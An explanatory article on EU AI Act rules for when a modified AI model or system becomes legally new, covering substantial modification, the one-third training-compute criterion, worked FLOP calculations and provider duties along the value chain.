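# When a modified AI model legally counts as a new model

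## Why does it matter legally whether a changed model is new?

Laws on artificial intelligence attach duties to particular products. The product may be an AI model (the trained network) or an AI system (the model plus the parts that make it usable, such as an interface, tools and filters). Both keep changing after release. Developers retrain them, customers adapt them to their own business, and anyone who can download a model can publish an altered copy. So these laws need a rule for when an altered product counts as new, with duties of its own. The European Union has two such rules, both tied to its AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force in August 2024. American lawmakers have drafted others, and the authorities that approve medical devices and aircraft have used rules on modifications for decades.

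Suppose a software firm in Lyon licenses and downloads a language model released by another company. The firm trains the model further on 50,000 old job applications and the hiring decisions that followed, adds a web page and sells the result to employers as a tool for sorting CVs. Someone has to write the model's technical documentation, but the original developer has never seen the job applications and the firm knows little about the original training. Someone also has to test the product before employers use it on real applicants. Who must do each task, and whether the firm's customers can still rely on any safety tests the original developer ran before release, depend on whether the firm has made a new model, a new system, both or neither.

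### How training changes a model

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, arranged in a fixed design called its architecture. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer starts with more or less random parameters and runs an enormous amount of text through the model, adjusting the parameters after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Most of a model's general ability comes from this stage.

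Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data. The Lyon firm's work on job applications is a typical example. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method to get models to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work through long problems. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can all change the same parameters. The resulting file doesn't show where one stage ended and the next began, so a lawyer can't tell from it when one model became another.

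One place to look is the amount of work. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a common type of language model, the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. About two are used to pass the text forward through the network, and about four to pass the error back and correct the parameters.

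One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (1.7 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If the Lyon firm started from this model and its 50,000 applications were 720 tokens each, or 36 million in all, one pass over them would take 6 × (1.7 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^6) ≈ 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP. That is a millionth of the original compute, because the parameter count is the same and the firm uses a millionth as many tokens.

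Developers may also estimate compute from their hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. What to count is partly a convention. For most general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the compute that goes directly into updating parameters, but it counts more when deciding whether a model belongs in the most capable class. In that case, if a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the total includes the compute for all 100. The total excludes compute spent on safety evaluations and the compute that trained a parent model whose outputs a developer uses to teach another model, a technique known as distillation.

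### The AI Act's two tracks

The AI Act has one track for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models, and the Lyon product involves both.

The high-risk track classifies AI systems by their use, regardless of the size of the model inside. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include tools that score exams, sort CVs for recruiters or rate loan applicants, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Act's Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, while Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety legislation. The main duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements.

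The track for general-purpose models applies according to what a model can do. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Whatever they do with it, its provider has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers who release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence are exempt from only the first two duties. The Act classes the most capable models as having systemic risk. The open-source exemption doesn't cover these models, and their providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

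Compute helps to draw both boundaries. Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Officials based that threshold on eight models with very roughly a billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The criterion is not decisive, because a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold can, exceptionally, be general-purpose. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

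The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. It has a firmer legal basis because it is in Article 51 of the Act, whereas the 10^23 figure comes from guidelines that guide the Commission's enforcement but do not bind providers. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Lyon firm's starting model, at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, is above the lower threshold and at about one twenty-seventh of the higher one. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but defends it as a measure that providers can estimate fairly easily.

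The two tracks also have different supervisors. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most systems. The AI Office also oversees systems whose maker built the underlying model.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

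AI models and AI systems carry separate duties and have separate supervisors, so it matters legally which of them a change affects. The line between them is disputed. The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model". For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of models.

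They trace most of the official wording back to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the outside environment, held within a larger system. Three years later it expanded the model to include what it had called the system's "operational logic", the mapping from inputs to outputs, and published a diagram in which inputs go directly into the model. By 2024 it was using "AI model" for input-output functions in general, which comes close to describing a whole system. The OECD also said that its definition of an AI system deliberately leaves liability aside. EU legislators drew on this vocabulary for a law meant to allocate duties, so the law's wording is imprecise too.

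Sun and colleagues describe disputes in which the distinction between a model and the system built on it mattered. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because system-level components had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, which changed the system, but any personal data the model had absorbed may well have remained in it.

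Their own proposal for today's neural networks defines the model as the trained parameters and the architecture, and the system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under that definition, a company that rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) or connects the model to a search engine changes the system but not the model, because the parameters stay the same. Adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains and attaches without changing the originals, are harder to classify. Since they are also trained parameters, they look more like part of the model than one of the system's other components.

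Changes to prompts can still cause harm. If the Lyon firm rewrote its instructions so that the tool scored loan applicants instead of job applicants, the model would stay exactly the same, so only the rules on systems could cover the change.

### What follows when a product counts as new

A finding that a product is new can make someone else responsible for it, require a fresh assessment, or bring an old product under a newer law. These effects often occur separately.

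Whether a modified general-purpose model counts as new matters mainly because it determines who is responsible for it. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Lyon firm used a millionth, so the original developer keeps the documentation duties for the model it released, and the firm takes on none for the altered version, however differently that version now treats a CV. Responsibility for a high-risk system can also pass to someone who makes a "substantial modification", roughly an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The original provider must then help the new one. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, it must hand over the technical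 documentation needed for the conformity assessment, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider had expressly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

A modified system may need a new assessment even when the same company remains responsible for it. The Lyon firm is the provider of the CV sorter from the first sale, so once the high-risk rules apply, it must assess the system before selling it. If it later retrains the tool on another year of applications, it is still the provider, but the evidence from the first assessment may be out of date. If the retraining is a substantial modification, the firm must assess the system again. Under the rules for models, it does not have to repeat the original developer's safety tests, because the Commission does not consider it to have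 made a new model.

Whether a change brings an old product under a newer law depends on timing. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give the dates for models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the dates for high-risk systems. It postponed duties that were due to apply from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

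| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses under Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |
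| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The EU has begun enforcing its rules on AI models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. More than 30 of the companies that received requests had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

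The provider of an older general-purpose model mainly gets more time to comply. A model that was on the market before August 2025 has until August 2027, whether or not it is changed, while a model that counts as new has no grace period. The European Commission also does not require the provider of an older model to retrain it, or make it unlearn material, where that is impossible for things already done, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify any such gap. The rules are much more lenient for older high-risk systems. Except for those intended for public authorities, a system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council specify that if a single unit was lawfully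 on the market in time, the provider can go on selling others of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. After a significant change, the provider must comply in full, including by completing a conformity assessment.

A firm that sells its CV sorter in November 2027 could thus keep selling it for years without putting it through the Act's assessment. It also has a reason to avoid changing the design, even where retraining would make the tool fairer or more accurate. It is hard to say how much the firm could change before losing that protection. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the 2026 Regulation does not clarify what counts as a substantial change to a design, and companies have to plan around the uncertainty.

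## When does a change make a high-risk AI system new under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system becomes a new system when someone makes a "substantial modification" to it. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

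A developer can therefore change a system freely before release. Release is when the developer first supplies the system in the EU in the course of business, free or for payment, or first puts it to use itself. Later changes are judged against the first conformity assessment, so a small change that nobody foresaw can meet the definition when a big one that the provider planned for does not.

The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank on regulation, gives examples of changes that affect them. One is retraining on new data that makes a system more accurate for some groups of people and less accurate for others. Another is adding functions that let the system use outside tools and act more autonomously. The definition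 doesn't depend on how much training a change took. Retraining the Lyon firm's CV sorter on another year of applications would use a tiny fraction of the original model's compute, but could still be a substantial modification if it changed how the tool ranked older applicants.

The word "affected" is a problem because it isn't limited to changes that make compliance worse. Read literally, it would cover retraining that simply made the CV sorter more accurate. CERRE suggests that official guidance should focus on significant effects on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability, and on new functions that create new or greater risks. It also notes that a substantial modification can take a system out of the high-risk class.

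### Who has to do what after the change

Under Article 43(4) and Recital 128, the modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. If the original provider made the change, it carries out the assessment. If someone else made the change and the system is still high-risk, Article 25(1)(b) makes that person the provider, and the original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system.

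This can surprise a company that thought it was only a customer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists what a provider must do before release: assess and reduce the product's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. The Act is designed for providers that do this work while developing the system, and compiling the documentation afterwards is harder.

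Article 25(1)(c) applies to systems that were not originally high-risk. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and the system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a high-risk purpose, even though nobody has altered the model.

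The rule is much less clear when nobody makes such a decision. Suppose the company gives all its employees the chat system as a general assistant. The HR staff still rank candidates by hand, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE doubts that this use is connected closely enough to recruitment to make the company a provider, but it can't rule it out. If a loose connection were enough, a great many ordinary users would become providers. A system that can plan and use other software could even perform a high-risk task without anyone asking it to. In such cases there is also no initial conformity assessment to compare the changed use with.

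Some systems go on learning after release, for example from users' feedback, and reassessing them after every adjustment would be unworkable. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system and its performance are therefore not substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the first conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, since anything beyond them could create risks that the provider never examined. Medical device regulators accept similar plans for future changes.

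### Where the test comes from

The AI Act borrowed the idea from the EU's general law on product safety. The European Commission explains that law in a handbook called the Blue Guide, and the 2022 edition contains three criteria for when a modified product becomes a new one:

- The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
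- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the product available or, where the law uses that concept, puts it into service.

All three have to apply. The AI Act's test is stricter on paper than the one it came from, because an unforeseen change of intended purpose is enough by itself, even if the new purpose is no riskier than the old one.

Under the Blue Guide, the manufacturer of a modified product doesn't have to repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. Software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. The Blue Guide is not binding, but a similar definition will have legal force for machines from January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

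The most similar definition is in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for hardware and software. It uses the same two tests, compliance and intended purpose. The consequences are also similar. According to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the modified product counts as newly placed on the market, and whoever makes or commissions the change becomes its manufacturer.

The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act tells manufacturers to judge a software update by checking whether it opens new routes of attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of risks they had already identified. The final version came out on 27 July 2026. It is not binding and contains 67 practical examples, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The Cybersecurity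 Coalition, an industry group that had objected to parts of the draft, welcomes revisions that make routine security fixes less likely to trigger heavy compliance work, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. These revisions would save the coalition's members money, but users also benefit if manufacturers have no reason to delay fixing a flaw.

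CERRE thinks the AI Office could copy this guidance's method, but not its thresholds, which concern only cybersecurity. The method would be harder to apply to a CV sorter. A security engineer can often tell from an update's design that it opens a new connection to the internet, but a list of changed parameters doesn't show how a retrained model will treat applicants over 50. The provider would have to test the model to find out whether the risk had changed.

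### A recruitment system and four smaller changes

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed it only for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined competency profile. Later, the retailer's HR department also uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion. The department feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends whether they suit the position.

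Promotion is a different use from recruitment under Annex III, and both the data and the functions are new. Unless the first assessment covered these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. It is less certain whether a single, smaller change by the retailer or the vendor would count.

**Wider use.** The retailer starts using the unchanged software for every job it advertises. CERRE would presume that a move from one Annex III use to another is substantial, but it finds an expansion within a single use ambiguous. The wording of Article 3(23) suggests that this is a modification, because the vendor assessed the system only for entry-level retail jobs. The change also matters in practice, because tests on applications from shop assistants are weak evidence of how well the system ranks accountants. But if the vendor had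 written "job applicants" in its assessment, the same change would probably not have been a modification.

**Routine retraining.** The HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE gives a change in accuracy across groups as an example of something that affects compliance. Whether the retraining made the system new, rather than counting as maintenance, would depend on how large the shift was and whether the vendor had planned for it. The retailer could measure the shift only by testing the system before and after each round.

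**Changed scoring weights.** The HR department uses the vendor's controls to change how much each factor counts towards a candidate's score and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. The vendor presumably expected customers to use the controls, though it may not have tested every setting. If it assessed the system only with the default weights, its results would not show whether the ranking stays fair when a customer triples the weight of unbroken employment.

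**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, which significantly affects the accuracy of the system's predictions. The vendor was already the provider, so the only issue is whether it must assess the system again. CERRE says this depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the update, or whether the exception for learning systems applies. That exception seems a poor fit, because the vendor has replaced the part that does the ranking and the system hasn't learned anything. The vendor also can't have tested the new model during the first assessment, because the model didn't exist yet. At most, it could have planned how to test a replacement.

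### Sorting changes by where they happen

To make such cases more predictable, CERRE recommends that the AI Office publish a four-layer typology of changes and lists of changes that usually do or don't count.

| Layer | Examples of changes |
|---|---|
| AI model | Fine-tuning on different data, training on new human feedback, distillation, a new architecture, new types of input, making the model unlearn material |
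| System | Adding external tools or data sources, adding software that lets the model act as an agent, revising the system prompt |
| Safeguards | Reconfiguring input or output filters, replacing guardrails, moving safety thresholds |
| Organisation | Changing human oversight, reassigning responsibility for monitoring, passing control from provider to deployer |

Only changes in the top row normally involve training. If an employer stopped having a recruiter check the CV sorter's rejections, the software would stay the same, but the change could still affect compliance because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. CERRE is open to supplementary numerical thresholds, for instance on performance, as long as they don't favour one technology over another.

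The Commission has promised to address these questions in guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the AI value chain, the series of companies that supply, build and use a system. Both topics are on its list for 2026, reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The guidelines on substantial modification do not appear to have come out, even in draft. In May 2026, more than three months late, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that these cover only classification and that guidance on compliance will follow. In November the Commission was consulting on another item from its list, a template for assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

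For now, a company can use the text of the Act, the Blue Guide and the examples for the Cyber Resilience Act as guidance. The Blue Guide may change, because the EU is revising the product-safety framework it is based on.

### When one update upsets other systems

All these tests compare a single system with its own first assessment. CERRE uses a hospital to show how that can go wrong. The hospital has four AI systems from different vendors and has linked them, so that the output of one becomes an input for another:

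- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during surgery, and is more cautious with patients whom System A has rated high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward and alerts staff when they get worse. It uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients whom System A has rated high-risk and looser ones for the rest, so that staff don't have to deal with too many alarms.
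- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from System C's estimates.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had described this kind of update in advance, so the change is probably not a substantial modification of System A. But the vendors of Systems B and C validated their products with the old risk scores. Suppose System A used to rate an 80-year-old as high-risk and now, more accurately, puts her in a lower class. System C would switch to the looser thresholds and might alert a nurse later than before. System C's performance could get worse even though nobody had changed it, and System D would take in the resulting errors.

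No vendor has made a substantial modification, yet the patient's care may have become less safe. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. If the Commission took the same approach to modifications, the update to System A would also be a change to the combined system. But nobody has assessed the combined system, so there is no baseline for judging the change. It's also unclear who the combined system's provider would be. The hospital connected the parts, but it may not have the expertise or access to test four vendors' models together.

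CERRE doesn't settle who should be responsible. It considers two other provisions particularly relevant: Article 25(4), which requires written agreements between a high-risk provider and its suppliers, and Article 72, which covers monitoring after release. Monitoring might at least reveal that System C had started to miss patients. A duty to warn the other vendors before the update would be better, but the Act has few rules on how companies in the value chain should notify each other of changes.

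### What a provider gains by planning ahead

The vendor of System A avoided a new assessment because it had described the update beforehand. Any provider can do the same, and CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. A vendor that assesses its recruitment system for all jobs, yearly retraining and a wide range of settings does more work at the start, but its customers can then adapt the system without becoming providers. If the vendor assesses only one narrow use, it saves money, but customers who go beyond that use have to pay for any new assessment.

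How much this weakens safety depends on what a provider has to do before a change counts as foreseen. The exception for learning systems requires the provider to determine the changes in advance and document them, while the general definition requires only that the provider foresaw or planned the change. If the Lyon firm wrote in its first assessment that it would retrain the CV sorter every year and replace the underlying model whenever a better one appeared, it would have foreseen nearly every later version without having tested any of them.

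The firm could instead commit to testing every new version on a fixed set of 2,000 applications before release, and to holding back any version that shortlisted women at a rate more than two percentage points below the rate for men. That would be a real safeguard, because it would also apply to models that don't exist yet. The definition doesn't clearly distinguish between these two kinds of planning, although only the second gives anyone a reason to trust the next version. This is perhaps the most important thing for the Commission to settle in its guidelines.

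This matters more because many providers assess their own systems. Among the uses listed in Annex III, the Act currently provides for designated outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely. The Lyon firm would therefore write its own first assessment, choose how many future changes to include, and later decide whether a given change was one of them. A national authority could disagree, but probably only after the firm had released the new version.

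Small changes can also add up. If each year's retraining lowered the share of women on the shortlist by one percentage point, the share would fall by five points in five years, even if no single update looked significant. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to providers' work.

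The paper generally recommends keeping routine changes outside the rule, because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems for fear of having to go through compliance again, and because they must monitor their systems after release anyway. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all members of CERRE, are among the companies that gave support or input to the series of papers, though the author alone is responsible for the views. Companies like these would gain from a lenient rule. The argument is still reasonable, since a provider that finds its tool marking down older applicants should be able to correct it quickly. A periodic check would allow quick corrections and still catch gradual drift, so it seems better than counting every retraining as a new system or counting none.

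### What changed in 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk rules, also rewrote parts of Article 25. The original provider already had to help a company that took over its role. The amendments specify what that help includes and add breaches of this duty to the infringements that authorities can fine.

As worded, the exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses suits the maker of a general chat system much better than the vendor of a recruitment tool, which is high-risk from the start. Even the chat system's maker may not be fully protected, because Article 25(4) separately requires suppliers of AI systems, models or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide, and it contains no such exemption. CERRE therefore finds it unclear whether a supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses might still have to help.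 Article 25(4) does exempt suppliers of tools and components under a free and open-source licence, but not suppliers of general-purpose AI models.

The duty to help also depends on the original provider learning of the change, and CERRE finds no direct obligation on the modifier to tell the provider. A vendor with thousands of customers may not know that one of them has turned its product into a new high-risk system until that customer asks for the documentation.

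Under the 2026 regulation, the test for systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules apply is instead whether their design has changed significantly. The test of foreseen and unforeseen changes doesn't work for these systems, because they may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act. Even if the Commission treats a significant design change as equivalent to a substantial modification, it will need another baseline, such as the design on the day the rules began to apply.

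A design that "remains unchanged" keeps its protection and a "significant change" ends it, but the European Parliament and Council do not address a design that has changed a little. A test based on design also does not fit some of CERRE's cases well. If the retailer had bought its recruitment system before December 2027 and later used it to rank applicants for every job in the company, it could argue that the design had not changed, even if the system ranked accountants poorly.

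## When does modifying someone else's general-purpose model make you its provider?

Under the European Commission's interpretation of the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the change took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

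The Act sets no test for when modifying someone else's general-purpose model makes you its provider. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, states that these models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act doesn't explain when a modified model becomes a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act also leaves open who is responsible for compliance after a modification.

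The test for high-risk systems can't fill this gap because it compares a change with the system's intended purpose and the provider's first conformity assessment, and a general-purpose model has neither. If an airline trains a model to answer questions about baggage and a bank trains the same model to answer questions about mortgages, neither has departed from a purpose the developer set.

### A legal test and a rule of thumb

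Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the work significantly alters how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. Any one of the three is enough, so training that made a model much better at finding security flaws, but no more versatile, could qualify. The Commission drew on the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls", to conclude that modifying a model shouldn't always make someone a provider.

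The one-third criterion is only "indicative", and the Commission says each case always needs its own assessment. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The criterion applies to downstream modifiers, meaning companies that are not the original provider and do not act on its behalf. (When the original provider continues training its own model, the Commission regards the result as the same model.) Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, where the customer chooses the data but the developer runs the training and keeps the parameters. It can then be unclear which of them modified the model. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor. That factor would favor treating the original developer as the one that made the change, even if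 it had never looked at the customer's data.

It's also unclear how much weight the compute figure has. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge instead describes the figure as a general presumption within a case-by-case assessment. Suppose a firm used 1% of the original compute and gave the model a dangerous new ability. The firm should be the provider under the wording of the guidelines, because the change in capabilities is significant, but it would not be under the wording of the FAQ. The guidelines are the more formal text and should prevail, but a firm that had read only the FAQ would have good reason to think it had no duties.

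### A small fine-tune and a heavy one

Suppose a legal publisher in Madrid downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, the original training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The publisher then trains the model three times over on 100 million tokens of court judgments, which takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the original compute.

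The model has the same number of parameters before and after, so that number cancels out:

modification ÷ original = (6 × P × D_mod) ÷ (6 × P × D_orig) = D_mod ÷ D_orig

D_mod and D_orig are the numbers of tokens in the modification and in the original training. For ordinary fine-tuning, the criterion is therefore whether the modifier trained on more than a third as much text as the original developer. The publisher would need more than 5 trillion tokens, which is nearly 17,000 times what it used and more text than almost any company has of its own.

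Reinforcement learning can reach the threshold with much less outside text, because the model generates most of what it learns from. Suppose a software company takes an open model with 30 billion parameters, whose training on 10 trillion tokens took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The company gives it 3 million programming tasks. The model makes 100 attempts at each task, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt, so it generates 3 trillion tokens. The company then runs the attempts through the model once more to update its parameters.

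| Step | Compute | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the attempts (about 2 operations per parameter per token) | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 10% |
| Updating the parameters (about 6 operations) | 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 30% |
| Both | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 40% |

The company is above the one-third threshold if it counts both steps and below it if it counts only the second. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The company could argue that writing an attempt doesn't update anything, while the Commission could reply that the update depends on the attempts. The guidelines don't settle this. If the original model had systemic risk, the company would probably have to count both steps, because the Commission's broader count for such models includes generating private training data. That broader count excludes training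 a separate model to score the attempts.

The approximation works only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large open models use only a fraction of theirs. The Commission's April 2025 draft counted only the active parameters for such models, but the final version limits the formula to dense models. A modifier has to use the same method for the original model's training and its own. If it counted all the parameters for the original but only the active ones for its own training, it could make its share look many times smaller than it was.

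### Why a third?

The draft, published as the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, also set the threshold at a third, but a third of a fixed amount of compute. At that stage the Commission planned to treat models as general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP, so anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify one would have taken on a provider's ordinary duties. The threshold for the additional duties that come with systemic risk was a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^24. The draft also applied these figures to developers who modified their own models.

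In both versions, the Commission bases its reasons for the threshold on the duties it triggers. The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model enough that authorities and customers need new documentation. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of data, which is relevant to the copyright policy and the summary of training content. And it doesn't think the original provider of a model with systemic risk could have foreseen how such a modification would change the risk.

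These reasons support giving duties to someone who changes a model a great deal, but they don't explain why the line is at a third rather than a tenth or a half. Neither version contains measurements of modified models. The argument about data is also weaker for reinforcement learning. If each of the software company's 3 million tasks were 500 tokens long, the company would have brought in 1.5 billion tokens from outside, or 0.015% of the original 10 trillion.

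The draft said that a modification above the threshold could be expected to change a model's "properties and behaviour". The final version mentions only the model's properties. Its legal test doesn't mention behaviour either, so a model that became less honest without becoming more or less capable would be covered only if the change significantly altered its systemic risk.

The Commission does explain why it moved from a fixed threshold to a relative one. Training on a given amount of text takes more compute on a model with more parameters. Under the draft's lower threshold, the Madrid publisher would have become a provider after about 8 billion tokens, whereas someone modifying a model with 1.7 billion parameters could have used about 330 billion. A relative threshold removes that difference. It also raised the limit, often by a very large factor:

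| Compute used for the original model | Draft limit | Final limit | Final limit if the original compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^21 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP (systemic risk) | 3.3 × 10^21 for ordinary duties, 3.3 × 10^24 for systemic-risk duties | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Under the final rule, the same amount of compute can make a firm the provider of a small model but not of a large one. A firm that uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP to modify the model in the first row uses 54% of the original compute and becomes its provider. For the model in the second row, the same amount is only 3% of the original compute, so the firm doesn't become its provider. The European Commission would regard this as fair, because 2 × 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters on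 about 20 trillion tokens, but a model with 70 billion parameters on only about 480 billion tokens.

However, the rule treats models equally only if their developers trained them on similar amounts of text. One of the Commission's own examples has 2.6 billion parameters and about 10 trillion training tokens, while another has 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. A firm that trained each model on the same 4 trillion tokens would use 40% of the original compute for the first and 11% for the second, so it would become the provider of only the first.

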